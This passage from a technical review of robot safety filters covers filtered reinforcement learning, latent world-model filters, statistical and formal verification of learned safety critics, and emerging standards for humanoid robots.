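| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training made most of the policies safer but not competitive. In the asymmetric game, it cut the early-termination policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer. The team attributes these results to the policies never having learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it had to correct. The advantage over unfiltered early termination in the asymmetric game is less certain, because that method's win rate had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points across five training seeds.

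Even the policy trained with the filter broke a rule in a tenth of its symmetric games, and a perfect filter would have prevented those violations. Its measured exploitability was 0.11, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the other methods. Some of the opponents had no filter, so the policy also did well against players the theorem doesn't cover. But the team measured exploitability with the strongest opponent among the policies it had already trained. An opponent trained specifically to beat the finished policy could do better, so the true exploitability may be higher.

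### Ten trials in each role against a human

A physical Go2 played the asymmetric game against a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. Trackers on both players supplied their positions, and the robot's own computer ran the policy and filter 50 times a second. The table gives the number of trials out of ten.

| Method | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: no violation | Defending: line held | Defending: no violation |
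|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

CPO had a perfect safety record in defence because it walked across the field without challenging the human. The human moved fastest against the filtered robot, with an average peak speed of 2.14 m/s when the robot attacked and 2.40 m/s when it defended, compared with 1.86 and 2.07 m/s against the early-termination policy.

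A lead of one or two trials over early termination could easily be chance. The physical robot also never ran the other policies with the filter added. These trials therefore show that the complete system can compete with a person, while the evidence for training with the filter comes from simulation.

### When a later filter works

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of training through a filter more directly. Its filter is a network that learns the smallest correction needed to pass a safety critic, while PPO trains the task policy on the corrected motion using only the task reward. On a version of the Circle task, the policy averaged a return of 19.2 with no violations. When PPO did not take the filter into account, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of runs were unsafe. A new policy trained with the finished filter averaged 18.5, again without violations, so one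 filter could work with more than one policy.

They then trained a simulated G1 humanoid with 29 joints to follow walking commands while keeping its whole body out of areas reserved for people. It succeeded in 99.95% of runs and achieved 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in 80% of runs. Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to the ideal version of their method, but state that the trained filter has no formal guarantee because of discounting and learning errors.

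A simple barrier filter added to the finished walking policy did almost as well as the learned filter. It kept the same 97% of the return, with about 12 unsafe runs in 4,096 compared with 2 for the learned filter. The barrier filter changed only the commanded walking velocity, and the policy had already learned to follow many velocities, so the corrections probably seldom put the robot in an unfamiliar situation.

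A filter's corrections can lower performance when they move a robot arm into positions unlike those in the demonstrations it learned from. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) added a barrier filter to two vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A real arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. The arm hit the obstacle every time without the filter and never with it. But a model trained on ordinary demonstrations often could not finish the task after the filter pushed the arm off its usual path. The table shows how often the filtered arm succeeded in 20 attempts per task.

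| Demonstrations | π0.5: sponge | π0.5: drawer | GR00T N1.5: sponge | GR00T N1.5: drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

All three sets contained the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from their variety. But the π0.5 model trained on varied paths still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the model avoided collisions in 80% of sponge attempts, and in only 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

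The designer can instead choose corrections that suit an existing policy. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) slows the robot along its intended path instead of pushing it off that path. In simulation, its task success rate was 51% higher than a barrier filter's, and on hardware the policies succeeded about 80% of the time with or without it. But slowing down cannot get a robot past an obstacle that stays in its path.

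One can also train the filter around a finished policy, as Chuang and colleagues did for the robot hand. They added random noise to the policy's actions to train the filter on more varied proposals. Training the filter took about 4 hours, whereas retraining the task policy to be safer would have taken 28 to 30 hours for most objects and 42 hours for the wineglass.

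## Robots that judge danger from camera images

The filters described so far need a way to measure failure, usually a distance or a height, but nobody has a formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. A camera does not show where each sweet lies in the bag, and simulators do not yet reproduce soft objects or liquids well enough. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learned the state, its dynamics and the failure set from recordings, and used them to build a safety filter for a real robot arm.

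### From recordings to a filter

The method has three training steps and one that runs on the robot:

1. The team trains a world model on recordings of the robot. An encoder compresses the camera images, together with measurements such as the gripper's position, into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state $\hat z'$ from the current one and the action $u$.
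2. People label the recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give safe latent states a positive score and failures a negative one, and takes the place of the margin.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a safety critic and a fallback policy inside the world model. Each rollout starts from a recorded image and continues with predicted latent states, so the arm spills nothing at this stage.
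4. In operation, a switching filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to, and intervenes unless the critic's value there is above a small threshold.

The classifier minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max\big(0,\ \delta-\ell(z)\big)+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}}\max\big(0,\ \delta+\ell(z)\big),$$

where the positive number $\delta$ stops the network from scoring everything as zero. With $\delta=0.5$, a safe image that scores 0.2 adds 0.3 to the first sum, and a spill that scores 0.2 adds 0.7 to the second.

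This classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. To detect danger earlier, the critic learns a discounted safety value $V(z)$, as in the ISAACS experiments, but it uses the world model instead of the equations of motion and has no opponent. If the world model's predictions are random, the critic learns an average over them, so even an exact solution would not give a worst-case guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use the worst of several sampled predictions instead. The recordings must also include some failures, because a model trained only on successful lifts has no basis for predicting a spill.

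### Tests on a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. The car drove at 1 m/s and had to steer around a round obstacle. The filter received images and the car's heading, and its world model learned from 2,000 random drives. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. For a critic that received the car's exact position, the figures were 1.1% and 0.8%. The team then started the car from 250 states from which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based fallback policy avoided it from 240 of them and the policy with exact positions from 246, so using images reduced accuracy only slightly in this test.

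In the second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule about distances would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the critic's value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected fallen blocks at step 28.

The task policy had trained with a penalty for toppling. For comparison, the team built a second type of filter, SQRL, on the same world model. SQRL estimates the risk of a future failure and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. The team ran each method 50 times.

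| Filter | Green block lifted safely | Red block toppled | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the failures from 18 runs to 10, but that difference could be due to chance. SQRL's problem is clearer, because halving the risk limit kept the arm from finishing most of its runs.

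For the real arm, the team recorded 1,000 sequences of random motion, 150 lifts of an open Skittles bag without a spill, and 150 lifts with a spill. A pretrained image encoder produced a latent state of 98,304 numbers. When a person steered the arm, the filter stopped a sharp pull on the bag's closed end and slowed a swing from side to side. It did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

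The team then tested the filter on two policies that imitate demonstrations. The weaker one learned from demonstrators who lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The better policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

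The team then replayed a motion known to cause a spill. The filter prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the tablecloth was black, but not with the stiffer bags of classic or peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented all these bags similarly, while the prediction network had learned how only one kind of bag moves.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to obstacle avoidance on a real Unitree G1. An external computer runs the filter, and the robot's walking controller carries out the resulting commands.

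### Safe predictions in unfamiliar situations

A world model always returns some prediction, even for actions unlike any in its data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, one of which it never entered in the recordings. When the model predicted the result of driving into that area, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A critic trained on such rollouts learns to rate the area as safe. The fallback policy makes the problem worse because it chooses the actions with the highest value, which can include dangerous actions that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

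Gaps in the data can also make a filter too strict. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on drives that only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat high uncertainty as a failure. They train five or ten small networks, each with different random starting weights, to predict the next latent state as a normal distribution. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. The uncertainty is

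$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The second term subtracts the randomness that each network already expects. Suppose two networks predict where a block will land, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If their means coincide, $u=0$. If the means are 2 cm apart, $u=0.38$. If each network expects a standard deviation of 2 cm, the same 2 cm gap gives only $u=0.12$.

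The new margin is

$$\tilde\ell=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\},\qquad \kappa>0.$$

The safety margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$. The critic therefore also learns to mark states as unsafe if the robot cannot avoid an unfamiliar transition from them. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on recordings kept out of training. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a danger.

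In a test with 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, the original latent filter classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, while the new one misclassified 5%. With 500 or more random drives, the two filters were equally accurate, so the new filter helps most when random drives are scarce.

A simulated arm then had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions. The last row uses a cruder measure of disagreement, which does not separate out the randomness the networks predict.

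| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty as failure | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

With a different task policy, trained on demonstrations, the original latent filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. The uncertainty-aware filter reduced it to 15% but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

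Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real robot playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower. Of their 720 recordings, 90 were failures. They replayed 50 motion sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the original latent filter and in 8% with the new one. A replayed motion cannot adapt to the filter's corrections, so this test measures how well the filter prevents collapses, not whether the robot can still play.

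If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot stops and waits for a person. The robot kept working after the target block changed colour but stopped when the scene looked very different. Stopping works for an arm bolted to a table, but a walking robot could fall if it stopped mid-stride.

Seo and colleagues' statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the whole filter. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise describes latent filters as valuable empirical safeguards that lack strict analytic guarantees.

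### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that crosses a slippery area, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks disagreed little even though their predictions were wrong, and earlier latent filters let the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly. At each step, it compares the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. It uses recent errors to choose a radius $q$, then searches for the lowest value within that distance of the next prediction:

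$$\bar V=\min_{\|z-\hat z'\|\le q}V(z)$$

If the predicted state has a value of 0.5 and moving in the worst direction lowers that value by 0.3 per unit of distance, the worst-case value is 0.2 for a radius of 1 and −0.1 for a radius of 2. The filter would intervene in the second case. In the slippery area, the growing errors widened the radius, and the fallback policy took over in time. The method also reduced failures in a simulated manipulation task and on hardware.

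Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius on runs similar to those used for calibration, but it does not limit how often the robot fails. The filter also has to observe an error before allowing for it, although it starts each run cautiously, with the largest permitted radius.

The encoder can cause errors too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can use only the information the encoder keeps. If the latent state does not record whether a bag is open, open and closed bags get the same value, and the filter must either restrict both or risk a spill. The paper compares three ways to use safety labels: training a classifier on a finished world model, including the labels in the world model's training, and training a separate encoder for safety.

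### Safety rules from an image or a sentence

The original method requires a new critic for each new rule. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by giving the critic an extra input, an image of what the robot must avoid. During training, any recorded image can be this input, and latent states similar enough to it count as failures. The user can then supply a new image while the robot runs. As before, the method learns both the failure set and the dynamics.

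Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, express the safety rule as a sentence. They found that giving explicit safety instructions to vision-language-action models can have little effect on the models' actions. They therefore use the encoder from one such model, π0.5, to combine the images, the robot's joint readings and the rule into one latent state. The same scene can then have different safety values under different rules.

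This critic learns from simulated steps, so it doesn't need a world model, but it does need labels that mark failures. A designer can write a formula for a rule about a fixed obstacle but not for a rule about spilling, so Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models for labelling failures. In three simulated manipulation tasks, the filter reduced violations and worked to some extent for rules it wasn't trained on. The filter has no formal guarantee, and wrong labels would add to the critic's own errors.

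### One critic for several robots

A hand movement that is safe for one robot arm can make another arm's elbow hit an obstacle. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one critic and one fallback policy for several two-armed robots. A pretrained encoder describes the scene and each link of the arms separately. The team supplements each link's description with its velocity and its position relative to the arm's reach. Further layers use distance and direction to relate each link to the parts of the scene. The critic scores every link and combines the scores using a smooth version of the minimum, so it can handle arms with different numbers of joints.

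The learned parts are the critic, the fallback policy and the layers that relate the arms to the scene. Each robot's geometry comes from its description file, and a simulator supplies the motion during training. The margin is an approximate distance, measured between spheres that enclose the robot and a box that encloses the obstacle, so it can be negative even when the robot is not touching the obstacle.

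The team tested five robots on five simulated tasks, with a drink box in the path of a planner that had no information about it. They trained five versions of the filter, leaving a different robot out of the training each time.

| | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| CrossSafe, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| CrossSafe, robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

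Among the robots used in training, the Aloha-AgileX had the largest drop in collision rate, from 66.4% to 13.3%. But the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 24% to about 2%, so it may have avoided the box largely by not completing its tasks.

When each robot was left out of training, the filter reduced collisions for four robots and increased them for one, the Piper. The hardest transfer was from robots with six joints per arm to the Franka-Panda, which has seven. The Franka-Panda's collision rate fell from 66.0% to 60.4%, and it completed slightly more tasks. Unfamiliar robots had a collision rate of 49.8% with filters trained on four robots and 54.4% with filters trained on one. This gain is small given the standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between trained models.

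The discount may contribute to the remaining collisions. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 25 steps a second, a collision one second ahead counts for 7% of its full weight. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter has no formal guarantee and that its collision rates remain relatively high.

### Provable filters around pretrained policies

A stronger guarantee is possible if only the task policy is learned. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* provides one for diffusion policies, which imitate demonstrations by turning random noise into a short sequence of actions. A planner converts each sequence into a smooth trajectory for the arm. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter checks a plan that follows this trajectory briefly and then brakes to a stop along the same path. It computes the space the arm could occupy during the plan and the space a nearby person could reach in that time. If the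 two do not overlap, the arm continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The safety proof is by induction, as for the predictive filters.

If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop and a person's hand can move at up to 2 m/s, the filter must treat everything within 40 cm of the hand, plus a margin for measurement error, as occupied. For tasks that involve touch, it permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is at most 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away, or 0.001 joules for the eye.

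In tests on a real arm, the unfiltered policies broke these safety limits on 56% of time steps and at least once in every run, while the filtered policies never broke them. When the arm sorted blocks next to a person's moving hand, it succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter and 43% with a barrier filter that pushed it off its path. The policies received no velocity readings, so that slowing down would not itself give them unfamiliar input.

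In simulation, braking barely changed the success rate. The policy completed 70% of tasks when the planner ran without braking, and 69% or 72% with it, depending on whether the filter allowed contact. The original controller completed 91%, and most of the drop came from converting the policy's hand movements into joint movements.

The guarantee holds for any policy, whatever its training data, as long as sensors locate the person within a known error, there are limits on how fast the person can move and accelerate, and the arm follows its trajectory closely. It covers harmful contact but not other failures, such as spills.

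*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer to Octo, a foundation model trained on data from many robots and tasks. The layer's method, ATACOM, needs a model of the robot that is linear in the action and a differentiable formula for each limit. It uses these to compute the directions in which the arm can move without breaking a limit, and converts every action into a movement in those directions. In air hockey, for example, the arm has to keep its mallet on the table's surface without crashing into the table.

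Tölle and colleagues trained Octo further on air-hockey demonstrations and tested it on a real robot at several stages of training. Without the layer, Octo broke the limits at every stage, and by larger amounts as training went on, even though the demonstrations were safe. With the layer, it stayed within the limits and scored more often. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the robot model and the formulas, and writing a formula for every hazard in a scene can be difficult. Tölle and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could help, but by 2025 such models had only added rules, such as keeping a cup upright, to existing limits.

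## How a learned filter can be checked before deployment

Most learned filters don't guarantee safety, because their critic only approximates the safety value function. But the critic is fixed after training, so before deployment engineers can test it on random states, try to prove it correct throughout a region, and repair it where it is wrong.

### Testing random states

The simplest test starts from the set of states that the critic rates as safe. An engineer draws states from this set at random, simulates the fallback policy from each one and counts the failures. Suppose 3,000 independent trials produce no failure. If the true failure probability were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

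$$(1-0.001)^{3000}=0.0497.$$

A filter that fails in 0.1% of cases or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the result supports a failure probability below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, also allow for tests in which some trials fail. If $k$ of $N$ trials fail, they calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure probability were $\epsilon$:

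$$p(\epsilon)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\,\epsilon^{j}$$

When $p(\epsilon)$ is no larger than a chosen $\beta$, the test supports a failure probability of at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$.

One failure in 3,000 trials raises the 95% bound to 0.16%, and three failures raise it to 0.26%.

If the bound is too high, the engineer can shrink the set by requiring a higher value from the critic, then test again. Each new threshold is another chance to pass by luck, so 95% confidence in a single test is too weak for a long search. Lin and Bansal set $\beta=10^{-16}$. At that level, a bound of 0.1% takes about 37,000 trials without a failure, only roughly 12 times as many as at 95% confidence.

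The researchers tested a DeepReach network for three cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. Their earlier method accepted only sets in which no sampled state failed, so a few outliers could make it discard a large region. In this test, that method certified a set as 99.999% safe. Accepting some failures lowered this figure to 99.974% but made the certified set 45% larger.

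The bound comes from scenario optimization, which imposes a requirement on a random sample instead of every possible case, and limits how often the solution can fail on new cases. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to measure how wrong a model's predictions tend to be, leads to the same result. Here each example is a simulated run, scored by its smallest margin. Lin and Bansal show that the safe fraction of the set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the probability that this fraction is below 99.9% is again 0.0497. They also prove that split conformal prediction, the widely used version, reduces to scenario optimization in general.

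The simulated runs can also improve the critic. Lin and Bansal retrained it to predict the margin that its own policy achieved, and weighted cautious errors a thousandth as heavily as optimistic ones. For a rocket with six state variables that had to land without entering no-go zones, the retrained critic yielded a sizeable set of states that was 99.99% safe, whereas the original had yielded none.

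Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, uses conformal prediction to bound the gap between a critic's value and the safety its policy achieves, and tests filters that combine several critics. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) continues the calibration while the robot runs. Its filter compares the critic's value before and after each step and adjusts the threshold at which the fallback policy takes over. The method limits how often, on average over time, the robot takes actions that the critic rates as unsafe, but it gives little assurance about dangers that the critic fails to recognise.

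### Conditions outside the test

The main advantage of sampling is that the number of trials needed for a given bound does not depend on the number of state variables, so 3,000 trials support the same bound for a quadruped as for a cart. But the bound holds only for states drawn the same way as the test states.

Suppose a robot fails from 0.1% of the states in its claimed safe set, all of them near doorways. If it encounters those states 50 times as often in deployment as in the random test, it starts from a failing state 5% of the time. More random trials would not reveal this, because they would only measure the 0.1% more precisely.

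Disturbances cause a similar problem. Lin and Bansal simulate the cars and the rocket without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Adding random pushes to the trials would help only a little, because a policy that withstands them can still fail against a trained attacker, as the quadruped's safety policy usually did.

Errors in the simulator also affect the results of simulated trials. Trials on the real robot avoid this problem, but 3,000 five-minute runs would take 250 hours. The real quadruped with the gameplay filter crossed rough terrain in all ten trials, which at 95% confidence rules out only failure probabilities above 26%.

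### Proving a condition for every state

Formal verification covers all the states in a region at once, including those that a random sample would almost never hit. For a barrier function $h$ and a fixed policy $\pi$, the verifier has to prove that

$$\nabla h(x)^\top f(x,\pi(x))+\alpha\,h(x)\ge0\quad\text{wherever }h(x)\ge0,$$

and that no failure state has $h(x)\ge0$. When a filter may choose the action, it is enough that some permitted action satisfies the inequality. If the action enters the model linearly and its limits form a box, the verifier needs to try only the corners of the box.

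A computer can check a condition at infinitely many states by computing a lower bound that holds for all of them. For example, the condition might be that $F(x)=x^2-x+0.3$ is positive for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives $x^2\ge0$ and $-x\ge-1$, so $F\ge-0.7$, which is too weak to prove that $F$ is positive. A better method replaces $x^2$ with a straight line that never lies above it, $x-0.25$. The $x$ terms then cancel, leaving $F\ge0.05$ over the whole interval.

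The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, applies this idea to entire networks:

1. It searches for a counterexample by following the gradient of the condition from many starting points. If it finds one, the certificate is wrong.
2. Otherwise, it encloses each nonlinear operation between straight lines and combines them into a linear lower bound on the whole condition.
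3. If that bound is positive throughout the box of states, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller pieces, where the lines fit more closely.

A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out before the check finishes, the verifier returns "unknown". To cover a bounded disturbance, the verifier treats it as an additional input and checks every combination of state and disturbance. Designers can also use the verifier's bounds as a training objective. For a quadrotor restricted to two dimensions, a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained only on counterexamples.

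Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified six neural barrier functions for systems with two to four state variables. The largest network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. The easiest proof took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an older solver, and the hardest took 36 minutes and examined 3 million regions. Despite these gains, larger systems would still be difficult to verify, because halving the range of each of a quadruped's 36 variables just once would produce 69 billion regions.

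A related method, *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025), proves a limit on how far a network departs from the reachability equation anywhere in its domain. Whenever a solver finds a state that breaks the limit, the network trains on that state and the solver searches again. The proven limit gives a set of states that are guaranteed to be safe. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) instead uses a grid to compute lower and upper bounds on the value function that account for the error the grid introduces.

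*ConDR* (2026) points out that correcting for the largest error can waste much of the safe set, because one badly approximated state enlarges the unsafe region everywhere. It therefore trains the value function to err on the safe side from the start. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) searches for counterexamples more systematically, so that the certificate is trained on the shape of the faulty regions and not just on scattered points. Its model of the robot's motion is itself a network fitted to samples, so the finished proof applies to the robot only as far as that model is accurate.

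### Repairing only the faulty part

A critic that fails a check may not need retraining. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) presents HJ-PATCH, an algorithm that places the learned value function on a grid and recomputes it only near the edge of its predicted safe set. Wherever even the best action cannot stop the value from falling, the algorithm lowers the value. It then checks the neighbouring grid points, because their values may now be wrong too. When no point near the edge needs changing, the remaining set is the largest safe set inside the one the network predicted. States that the network wrongly classified as unsafe stay excluded.

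In simulations of a cruise control with two state variables and of two quadcopter models, this was 10 to 100 times faster than recomputing the whole grid. The guarantee covers only the grid points, not the states between them. The method makes the exponential growth less severe but doesn't remove it. With ten values for each of six variables, a surface through the grid has about 100,000 points, compared with a million in the whole grid. For a quadruped with 36 variables, even the surface would have about $10^{35}$ points.

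A certificate can also become outdated after deployment, for example when someone leaves a crate in a mine that an inspection robot patrols. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the new obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they first try to adjust only the certificate by solving a linear program. If that fails, they adjust the policy as well, and as a last resort they retrain both within the box.

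Even if both certificates are valid, the robot could lose its guarantee when it crosses between their regions. The method therefore computes the states through which the robot can enter and leave the box, and checks that the two certificates are compatible there. On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, every repair succeeded, taking tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long when it worked. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average. A repair that takes tens of seconds is fast enough for an obstacle that stays in place, but too slow for a person who steps into the robot's path.

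### What the checks take for granted

All these methods take the disturbance bound, the failure set and the state as given when they check the filter. The quadrotor that hit the ground when a fan was blowing had a correctly computed safe set for its assumed bound, and analyzing the filter could not have revealed the fan. Flight data can show that a bound is too small, but a year without a violation does not prove that it is large enough.

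Designers choose which outcomes to include in the failure set. The gameplay filter's failure set includes only falls, so a robot that knocked over a child but stayed on its feet would pass every test based on that definition.

An error in the measured state can also cause a perfect filter to fail. Suppose the cart's sensor reads 11 m when the wall is 10 m away. With 3 m/s² of guaranteed braking, the filter permits a speed of $\sqrt{2\cdot3\cdot11}=8.1$ m/s, and under the worst disturbance the cart hits the wall at 2.4 m/s. If the designer knows that the sensor can be wrong by at most a metre, the filter can subtract a metre from each reading. But that limit is then another assumption that testing the filter cannot confirm. Lv and colleagues' repair similarly depends on the perception system correctly identifying the new obstacle.

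### Standards for robots that can fall over

Industrial safety standards have only begun to address legged machines. According to the proposal for a new international standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the existing standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not apply in factories.

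The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to the entry *ISO/WD 25785-1* from the Serbian standards institute ISS. By mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, several stages short of publication. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. The draft applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it does not cover household robots. A second part will cover how companies integrate such robots into their sites.

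According to ISO's abstract, these robots could become unstable without power. This rules out the usual emergency response of switching the machine off, at least while it is standing. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a different response in Agility Robotics' latest humanoid, which drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, as 北京日报 (Beijing Daily, 2026) reports in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people and require the robot to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second. Many of the other figures concern competence, such as picking up rigid objects with one arm in at least 90% of attempts. Twenty-nine successes in a row would support that rate at 95% confidence, which is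 about a hundredth of the trials needed to support a failure probability of 0.1%. An international standard for legged robots, which Jin (2026) describes in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, also tests performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

Neither ISO's abstract nor the Chinese requirements that Beijing Daily describes establish whether a neural network may itself be the safety function. The abstract does not mention learned components.
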